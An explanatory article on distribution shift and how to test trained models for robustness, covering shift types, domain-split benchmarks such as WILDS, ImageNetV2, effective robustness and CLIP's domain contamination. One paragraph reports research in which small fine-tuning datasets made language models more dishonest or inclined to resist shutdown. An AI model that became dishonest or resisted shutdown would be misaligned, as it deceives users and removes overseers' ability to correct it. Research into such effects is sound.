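# Robustness of trained models when inputs differ from their training data

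## What distribution shift is and why trained models fail under it

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a model's error can rise when a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their wording, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis-risk model used at hundreds of US hospitals that performed substantially worse there than its vendor had claimed.

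Researchers took a while to settle on a name for differences between the training and test distributions. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed six, from "concept drift" to "fracture points", and proposed "dataset shift" for any such difference. Newer papers mostly call it "distribution shift".

### What a held-out test can guarantee

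A supervised model is a function f that maps an input x, such as a photograph, to an answer y, such as "cat". Developers collect n examples, each an input with its correct answer, from a training distribution P. They also pick a loss ℓ(f(x), y), which in the simplest case is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over the examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

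This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. The average training loss is a substitute for the expected loss on a new example from P, which the developers cannot compute. To check that the model has not merely memorised its training examples, they hold out a random sample of the data and measure the loss on it. Low loss on the held-out examples is good evidence that the model will perform well on future inputs from P.

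Average loss on the training distribution is not by itself evidence about performance on a deployment distribution Q, because the expected loss under Q is a different average. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes the worst case, in which the inputs stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A classifier that was 99% accurate becomes 1% accurate, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone because they are the same as before.

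*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a model can fail under a new distribution Q even when the correct answer for every input stays the same. The learner has labelled examples from the training distribution P but only unlabelled inputs from Q. No algorithm can guarantee success in this setting unless the inputs from P and Q also resemble each other and a single rule that the model could learn has low error on both. Anyone who expects a model to work under Q is therefore assuming something about how Q relates to P, even if they haven't stated it.

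### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The left side is how often each input occurs times how likely each class is given that input. The right side is how often each class occurs times how likely each input is given that class. The standard names for shifts depend on which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables, which statisticians call covariates, changes from P(x) to Q(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then used on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

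Under label shift, P(y) changes to Q(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor built in August and then used during an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 patient in 100 has pneumonia, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, 9 cough and have pneumonia and 99 cough and don't, so a patient with a cough has an 8% chance of pneumonia. In the outbreak, 1 patient in 10 has pneumonia. The cough rates within each group are the same as before, but now 90 coughing patients have pneumonia and 90 don't, so the chance rises to 50%.

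Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. In the United States, a request for "a coke" can mean one brand in one place and any soft drink in another. Training a model on more data from the first place won't help it in the second, because the answers in that data are wrong there.

Subpopulation shift changes the mixture of groups that were already present in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, Σ α_g P_g, and the deployment distribution as the same sum with new weights, Σ β_g P_g. Take a classifier that errs on 5% of daytime images and 30% of night images. Its training data are 90% day, so on held-out data its error is

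0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

The customer runs it around the clock, with day and night in equal parts, and the error becomes

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

The model is as accurate on day images and on night images as it was before. Its overall error is 5 + 25q per cent, where q is the fraction of images taken at night, so the error rises by 2.5 percentage points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of night images.

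These categories overlap, and the day and night case is also a covariate shift if each image keeps its correct answer. Researchers have also used the terms inconsistently. In one of the definitions of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected in their 2012 survey, P(y|x) changes, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Real shifts often change several factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called such combinations rare and considered them impossible to solve, but that view has not lasted. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses what happens when one follows the other.

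*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be told apart from the data alone. The difficulty is clear when the deployment inputs have no labels, because any change in their frequencies is consistent with covariate shift. Knowledge of how the data arise usually settles the question. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease spreads, it is reasonable to assume that the symptoms of each disease stay the same while the number of cases changes.

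The kind of shift also depends on the field. In computer vision, people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from, so most shifts are in the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) finds that changes in P(y|x) are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes of both the inputs and the answer). According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), an observed change in P(y|x) can come from a changed causal mechanism, a hidden confounder whose distribution moved, or biased selection of the patients on record. These causes look alike in the statistics but need different remedies.

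### Inside and outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. A shift from 10% night images to 50% stays inside the support of the training distribution P, because P already includes some night images. The developers can therefore correct for the shift with the labelled night images they already have, for instance by giving them a larger importance weight in training.

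Now suppose the customer installs infrared cameras, and the training data contain no infrared images. Two models that agree on every image P can produce may give opposite answers on infrared ones, and nothing in the training data favours either model. Choosing between them requires either labelled infrared images or an assumption, such as that an object's outline identifies it regardless of colour. The cartoons in the cat-and-dog example have the same problem if the training set held only photographs. Covariate shift doesn't change the correct answer for any input, but the model may have had no chance to learn the answers for the new inputs.

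Yang and colleagues call this situation attribute generalisation, where an attribute has zero probability in training and positive probability in use. With finite data, the line between zero and very low probability is blurry. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so it is only just inside the support of the training distribution.

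Cai and colleagues deal with the blur by comparing P and Q where both are common. They define a shared distribution S, whose density at x is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) and is therefore small wherever either density is small. Write R_P(x) for the model's expected loss on input x when the answers follow P, and R_Q(x) for the same when they follow Q. The rise in loss from P to Q then splits exactly into these terms:

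- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from more of the hard inputs that training already covered
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], from changed answers to the same inputs
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from inputs that were rare or absent in training

For the day and night classifier, S is about 79% day and 21% night, which gives an error of 10.1%. Of the ten-point rise, 2.6 points come from hard but covered inputs and 7.4 points from inputs that were rare in training. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between these two terms is somewhat arbitrary. The useful result is that none of the rise comes from changed answers, which means the old labels are still good.

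### Why the error rises

The model's error is higher at night partly because it had too little training on inputs that later become common. ERM minimises an average, and when 90% of the examples are day images, a one-point improvement by day lowers that average nine times as much as a one-point improvement by night. A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to use it on day images. There may also be too few night images to learn from. To get back to an average error of 7.5% with equal parts day and night, the developers would have to reduce the night error from 30% to 10%.

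More data of the same kind does not help when the model relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer very well. But the model is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so in use the lesions have not been marked yet. Relying on the ink was still consistent with the training objective, because a model trained only for low error under P should use it.

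Dive into Deep Learning has a similar story about a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Its developers added synthetic training images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector learned to recognize that texture, so it did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models also relied on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, so their accuracy dropped when a familiar form appeared in a different area. The study did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because nobody outside the companies could confirm what data those models were trained on.

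A model can also fail when it has plenty of data and doesn't have to rely on a misleading feature, because several rules can fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. For example, a second day and night classifier might have 6.5% error by day and 16.5% by night. Its held-out error is 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 16.5% = 7.5%, the same as the first classifier's. But when half the inputs come from night, its error is 11.5%, compared with 17.5% for the first. A developer who looked only at the held-out score would have no basis for choosing between them.

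Their clearest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the first weeks, but in the standard model the first leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 5%. The setting a fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

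Neural networks behave in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease likewise varied more on images from a camera type missing from training than on the standard test set. This spread distinguishes underspecification from the ink problem, because copies that had all been forced by the training data to learn the same bad feature should have failed alike.

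### Language models and their several training distributions

Those image models are six years old, and most of the newer evidence concerns language models. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as a set of questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

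The usual definitions of distribution shift also apply to foundation models, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the shifts they face into covariate, label and concept shift. But "the training distribution" is ambiguous for these models because each training stage has its own. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which can be familiar from pretraining but new to fine-tuning. If the model then fails, it has the knowledge but isn't following the instruction, which needs a different fix from missing knowledge. Companies also often keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an input is in-distribution.

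Fine-tuning also changes how models behave on subjects far from its examples. Models trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century, and models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list these cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, along with a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They then automated the search for such data and produced 6,575 small datasets that each induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown.

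Machine-learning researchers who read samples from 64 of the datasets identified an induced behaviour 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. The search favoured data with unexpected effects, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning data are probably easier to predict. Still, the Opus 4.7 data did not come from such a search, and reading the training set evidently gives even an expert only weak evidence about what a model will do outside it.

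### What to ask before choosing a test or a remedy

A practitioner should begin by identifying what will change after training, such as the cameras, the customers, the season, or the share of night images. The description should be specific enough to show which inputs will become more common and whether the training data included any of them. A general statement that real-world data is messier is true but doesn't help in choosing a benchmark.

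The right fix for a drop in accuracy depends partly on whether the correct answers have changed for the same inputs. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts employment from census records. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy is 70% there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the people the model already found hard, its developers can refit it on the West Virginia data, giving those people more weight. If Maryland has kinds of people that West Virginia mostly lacks, they need to survey those people. But if people with the same recorded traits have different chances of a job in Maryland, the old labels are misleading, and the developers need either new labels or a new variable that explains the difference.

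How much of this anyone can check depends on the available deployment data. Unlabelled inputs show which inputs have become more common, but not whether the correct answers have changed. A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to measure the error but too few to train a new model, the situation Cai and colleagues imagine for Maryland. Before launch there may be no deployment data, so the choice of test depends on a guess about Q.

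## Choosing or building a test for the shift that matters

To build a test from a guess about what will change, developers need a variable for splitting their existing data. If the model will run at hospitals that supplied no training images, that variable is the hospital.

People testing a model for a shift should write down what they expect to change and what they expect to stay the same. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a method in which the user names the variables whose distribution may change, the variables whose distribution must not, and a fraction of the population, say 20%. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model has the highest average loss. Low loss even there is evidence of robustness to that kind of shift. The method requires no new data, but it can't test the model on inputs that the existing data lack.

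### Splitting by domain

If the data come from several domains, such as hospitals, the developers should hold out whole domains. A random split puts every hospital in both the training and test sets, so it only measures accuracy at hospitals in the training data.

Random splits can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, has about 450,000 small image patches, but they come from only 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Many patches overlap, so a random split would test the model partly on tissue from its training images.

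In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted Camelyon17 and nine other datasets to measure shifts that occur in real use. For Camelyon17, they trained on images from three hospitals, used a fourth hospital to choose the model's settings, and tested on a fifth. An image classifier trained by ERM was 93.2% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on patches from the fifth hospital. These results are for a small network from 2020, so they are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The 93.2% is also slightly inflated, because the held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches.

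Developers use the fourth hospital to choose the best of the many versions of a model they try. If they chose by score at the test hospital, that score would no longer be a fair estimate for a new hospital. The model scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, almost 15 points more than at the fifth, the test hospital, so a result from one held-out hospital doesn't reliably predict the result at another. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to having selected the model on the fourth. They had also deliberately chosen the most unusual-looking hospital as the test hospital.

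A test should report accuracy for each group as well as the average. On CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, a classifier correctly labeled 92.2% of online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues also measured its accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned each of eight demographic identities, and in the worst of these groups it was 56.0%.

### When the new examples are just harder

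A model can do worse on a new test set because the examples in it are hard for any model, including one trained on similar examples.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a second test set for the ImageNet photograph collection. The researchers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period, asked paid workers which ones showed the intended object, and kept 10,000. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, and the best one went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling explains about one point of that. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, but they should have lost the most if years of tuning models against the old test set explained more of the drop.

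The best explanation they found was the choice of images. For each photograph they knew what fraction of the workers had said it showed the intended object. In the main version of ImageNetV2 they matched these fractions to those of the original test set, and the average was 0.73. They also made two other versions from the same pool of photographs:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average fraction of workers agreeing | Average change in accuracy |
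|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest fraction | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had checked the labels by hand in all three versions, so a detail of test construction that most papers would leave to an appendix changed accuracy by 14 points. The models in the study date from 2018 and earlier, but the warning about test construction still applies. Repeating the data collection can show that a score is fragile, but not what makes the new images harder. Recht and colleagues could only suggest possible causes, such as object size and unusual poses.

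A second model, trained partly on the target domain, can separate difficulty from shift. Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on P and tested on Q. The usual comparison is A(P→P) − A(P→Q), in which the two test sets contain different examples. Now train another model on M, a mixture of examples from P and Q with the same total size. The drop splits into two parts:

A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(P→P) − A(M→Q)] + [A(M→Q) − A(P→Q)]

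The first bracket is the part of the drop that remains when the model has trained on examples from Q, and it mostly reflects difficulty. The second is the additional drop from not having trained on them, measured on the same test examples, so it better estimates the effect of shift. Training the second model on Q alone would give an even cleaner comparison, but developers rarely have enough labelled data from Q.

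GlobalWheat, part of WILDS, tests whether a model can find each wheat head in overhead photographs of fields. A model trained on European fields was 77.1% accurate on other European photographs and 51.2% accurate on photographs from North America and Australia, an apparent loss of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training photographs with half of the test photographs and trained again. On the remaining half, the new model was 63.3% accurate and the original was 49.6% accurate. The effect of the shift was therefore 13.7 points, about half of the apparent loss.

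The mixture also showed which photographs were hard even with local training data. In one set from Arizona, the model with local training data reached only 34.7% accuracy, because of strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. In one from Kansas, local training data raised accuracy from 48.9% to 73.3%, so those fields were unfamiliar but not especially hard.

The simple comparison can also understate the drop. On RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of cell images, it gave a drop of 6.0 points between experimental batches that were in training and batches that were not, while the comparison with the mixed model gave 9.9 points. The simple comparison gave a smaller drop mainly because the new batches happened to contain more of a cell type on which the models were more accurate.

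For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved a single slide from the fifth hospital into training. Accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift caused much of the original drop. The shift's full effect may be larger than this gain, since one slide is very little training data.

### Artificial changes and shifts from real use

A developer who wants to know the cause of a failure can change one thing at a time. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test photographs to which software has added noise and other defects. Each damaged photograph has an undamaged original, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from the damage. ObjectNet has new photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, so it is a closer match for, say, a household robot that will find chairs lying on their side.

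Robustness to artificial changes sometimes carries over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs, but also studies in which models that performed well on corrupted images did not perform well on a different dataset. Training sets of billions of web images probably already contain many noisy and blurry ones, so later benchmarks such as LAION-C use more unusual distortions.

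An artificial change is also more useful if its size corresponds to something measurable. *REOBench* (2025) applies twelve kinds of corruption to satellite images. *RSPDBench* (2026) argues that the severity of these corruptions is not tied to the specifications of any sensor, and simulates known defects of satellite products instead. For tissue slides, *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes in staining towards measured targets. A laboratory could then compare its own level of staining with the level at which a model fails.

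Shifts from real use are more convincing but harder to interpret, because several things change at once. A new hospital has different scanners, stains and patients. For the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They left out several real shifts that did little harm, including one between locations in images for self-driving cars. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing remedies, but it can't show how often real shifts substantially reduce accuracy.

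Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, combined shifts under controlled conditions. In one of their datasets, dSprites, the model has to name the shape in a simple drawing. In training they could make colour predict the shape, make one background rare, leave out one size, or do all three. In the test set every combination of attributes was equally common. They made 33 such training sets from each of five datasets and added three real datasets, including Camelyon17. This gave them 168 pairs of training and test data, on which they trained and tested more than 100,000 models.

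Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. The exception was the spurious feature, such as colour that predicted shape. It was the hardest single shift, and adding the other shifts made almost no difference. A developer with time for only one controlled test should probably test for a spurious feature.

Jeon and colleagues also tested models that classify images in response to a written prompt. Changing only the prompt's wording moved the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, between 49% and 86% on dSprites. GPT-4o was steadier on dSprites, but its accuracy varied by 11 points on a set of celebrity faces. Developers should use the same prompts for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, or they may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of shift.

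### Recent tests of satellite and pathology models

Two benchmarks from 2026 provide little evidence that pretraining on large, varied collections of data makes foundation models less sensitive to changes of place or equipment.

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight foundation models for satellite data on 11 tasks, with five types of shift that included new places, periods and sensors. The models did around 20% worse out-of-distribution, whatever their size, architecture or training method. Pretraining on satellite data seems to have given no extra protection, since general-purpose vision models and models without such pretraining were about as robust. Some of the 20% drop may come from harder images rather than the shift itself, because the paired test sets contain different images. No model was best throughout, and with full fine-tuning, each of the top three ranked first on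 one or two types of shift. For a buyer who expects a new sensor, the sensor results are therefore more useful than the average.

PathoROB is a benchmark for pathology models, which analyse images of tissue. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) used it to test 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres. A foundation model turns each image patch into a list of numbers, and patches with similar lists are neighbours. PathoROB measures whether a patch's neighbours share its type of tissue or only its medical centre.

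*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula. For each patch i, take the k nearest neighbours, leaving out those from the same physical sample. Let SOᵢ be the number with the same tissue class but another hospital, and OSᵢ the number with another class but the same hospital. The robustness index is

R = Σ SOᵢ / (Σ SOᵢ + Σ OSᵢ)

Neighbours that match on both or on neither don't count. If, over all patches, 300 neighbours matched only by tissue and 100 only by hospital, the index would be 0.75. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. In the lowest-scoring model, slightly more neighbours matched only by hospital than only by tissue. The scale is worth checking when comparing papers, because an earlier form of the index, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models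 are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), could exceed 1.

According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, the hospital could be identified from the models' numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy. This is harmless if a classifier built on those numbers ignores the hospital. But when one hospital supplies mostly healthy tissue, it becomes a spurious feature, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer images. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal for this reason.

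Kömen and colleagues found that models with a low index also tended to generalise worse. But the index doesn't measure error rate, so a developer who has narrowed the choice to two or three models still needs to test them on data from a held-out hospital.

### Language tests that were too easy

Many early language benchmarks used shifts that barely affected the models. Koh and colleagues examined sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a review is positive or negative, on Amazon reviews from new product categories and later years, and on Yelp reviews from new users and later years. They found no appreciable drop in accuracy. People use much the same words to complain about a toaster as about a novel, so nearly any competent model would look robust on a benchmark built from such shifts.

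Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this with BOSS (2023), looking for test datasets that differed clearly from the training data and were difficult for trained models. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), BOSS covers five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and question answering, each with one large, varied training dataset and three test datasets from elsewhere. The sentiment models are trained on Amazon reviews, and one of their test datasets is DynaSent, whose creators collected sentences that existing sentiment models were likely to get wrong.

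That makes BOSS a harder test, but it also makes the effect of shift hard to separate from the difficulty of the examples. Sentences chosen to fool sentiment models would probably be hard even for a model trained on similar sentences, so a drop in performance on DynaSent is not purely an effect of shift. BOSS is also three years old, and current language models may well have been trained on text from all of its sources, in which case the test datasets are no longer new to them.

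### A worked split with five hospitals

Suppose a company has 40 tumour slides from each of five hospitals, A to E, all from different patients. It wants to sell a detector to other hospitals, so the variable that will change is the hospital, and each hospital takes a turn as the test. When it is E's turn, the company does the following:

1. It reserves 5 slides from each of A to D as an in-distribution test, which leaves 140 slides for training.
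2. It compares three learning rates (how far each training step changes the model). For each rate it trains on three of the four hospitals, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each of the four has been left out once. It keeps the rate with the best average. No slide from E plays any part.
3. It trains on all 140 slides at that rate and tests on 20 slides from E.
4. It replaces 20 of the 140 training slides with E's other 20, trains again at the same rate, and tests on the same 20 slides as before.

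All five rounds take 40 training runs. Step 2 needs only 30 of them, because a model trained on A, B and C can be tested on D when E is the test hospital and on E when D is. Here are some invented results, in per cent:

| Test hospital | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy without local training slides | Accuracy with local training slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| B | 94 | 90 | 94 |
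| C | 95 | 89 | 92 |
| D | 94 | 84 | 85 |
| E | 95 | 71 | 91 |

At hospital D, accuracy is 10 points below the in-distribution figure, but training on D's own slides recovers only 1 of those points. D's slides are hard, perhaps because the tumours are small, and the company needs a better detector more than a remedy for shift. At hospital E, accuracy is 24 points below the in-distribution figure, and training on local slides recovers 20 of them. The company should find out how E stains and scans its tissue, and whether the company's customers do the same.

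Differences of two or three points in this table may be noise. On Camelyon17, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits a result on that dataset for ten runs. The company should also repeat its runs, at least for the final models.

The average without local slides is 85%, and the worst hospital is at 71%. The company should give customers both figures. It has data from only five hospitals, and the model did very badly at one of them, so the company can't promise 85% to a sixth. A few dozen slides from a new hospital would improve that estimate, but cutting more patches from the same slides would hardly help.

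## Judging whether a score shows robustness

Suppose a company tests two tumour detectors at a hospital that supplied no training data, and one is 68% accurate and the other 62%. The first may be more accurate everywhere, including at the hospitals that supplied the training data, so its higher score alone doesn't show that it is more robust to a change of hospital.

### Comparing with what in-distribution accuracy predicts

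Recht and colleagues found that models were less accurate on ImageNetV2, their second test set for ImageNet, than on the original. Models that were more accurate on the old test set were also more accurate on the new one, and a plot of new accuracy against old was close to a straight line. Taori and colleagues later found similar lines for ImageNet models on other test sets, including ObjectNet.

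In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models to see how far the pattern extends. For ImageNetV2, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy among 219 models. For satellite images taken years after the training images, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. In several of the tests, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more data from P, only moved a model along the line.

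The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues use the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If A_P and A_Q are a model's accuracies on P and Q, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(A_Q) ≈ s · Φ⁻¹(A_P) + c

where the slope s and the intercept c come from fitting a line to many ordinary models trained on P.

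Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case in which different models would share a line. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with direction θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its probit accuracy is a ratio of signal to noise. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it, so this movement barely affects accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's ratio by about α/γ, which puts them all near one line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that was 80% accurate falls to 72%, and one that was 95% accurate falls to 88%.

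Real photographs don't form round clouds, so this is more an illustration than an explanation. But it suggests that a model could score above the line only if its training data contained some information about the direction of the shift.

Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's height above the line:

effective robustness = A_Q − Φ(s · Φ⁻¹(A_P) + c)

Suppose the fitted line has s = 0.9 and c = −0.45. At 80% in-distribution accuracy it predicts 62% out-of-distribution accuracy. A model that scores 68% there has an effective robustness of 6 points. Here it is with two other invented models:

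| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy the line predicts | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | 68% | +6 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 74% | −2 points |
| C | 60% | 41% | 50% | +9 points |

A company that just needs a working detector should choose model B, which makes the fewest mistakes on the new distribution. Effective robustness is more useful to someone who has invented a training method and wants to know whether it does more than raise overall accuracy. A is a success by that standard, but B isn't. Model C has the highest effective robustness but is the worst of the three to use, so a paper that reports only effective robustness leaves out important information about how well the model works.

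The test set must also be large enough to measure a 6-point difference reliably. With 1,000 independent test images, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from sampling alone.

### When the line weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the test hospital on Camelyon17, a tumour dataset from five hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% at the test hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a high in-distribution score here, and effective robustness can't be measured because it needs a linear trend as its baseline.

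Some artificial changes break the pattern too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation after the researchers added ordinary random noise. The simplified case predicts this, because such noise changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. When they added noise whose correlations matched those of the photographs, the figure rose to 93%.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse on shifted inputs. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink can illustrate this with invented numbers. If ink alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images and lesion shape does for 80%, a model that uses the ink scores 95% in-distribution but about 50% once the ink is gone, while a model that uses the shape scores 80% in both cases. Among models between these extremes, those that rely more on ink will score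 higher in-distribution and lower in use.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that noisy labels can produce the same reversal when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. To fit a mislabeled photograph, a model has to use some accidental detail of it. Relying on such details may do little harm on P, but it adds errors if they change under Q. Larger training sets didn't fix this and could make it worse.

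Developers should plot in-distribution scores against shifted scores for about a dozen of their own models before relying on a trend line from someone else's paper. If the points are scattered or slope downwards, choosing the model with the best in-distribution score is a bad way to prepare for the shift.

### Whether the test was new to the model

A model can also score above the line because its training data included the kind of input that the test treats as new. This is called domain contamination, and the best evidence on it concerns CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions.

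CLIP did much better than earlier models on ImageNet-Sketch and similar tests, which replace photographs with renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. Renditions are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, where renditions are common, so its scores might be weak evidence of how well it handles a style missing from its training data.

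Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, retrained CLIP after removing renditions from the training data. They started with about 200 million captioned web images, labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural, which left 57 million images. They also removed misfiled images from the tests, since some supposed rendition tests contained photographs.

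Each CLIP model in this comparison saw 57 million training images. The figures are average accuracies on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Tests with natural images | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Its accuracy on natural images rose slightly, so the filtered data weren't worse in general. Some ability carried over, since 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far better than guessing. However, a few misfiled renditions among the 57 million training images may have contributed to that score.

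An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed only the training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of that filtered training set was still renditions. Training on a sketch of a cat teaches a model what sketches look like, even if the test has only sketches of other animals. Searching for duplicates is therefore not enough to show that a test is new to the model.

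Effective robustness doesn't solve the problem either. The model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as the others on changes between different kinds of photographs, but much less on renditions. CLIP's effective robustness came largely from what was in its training data.

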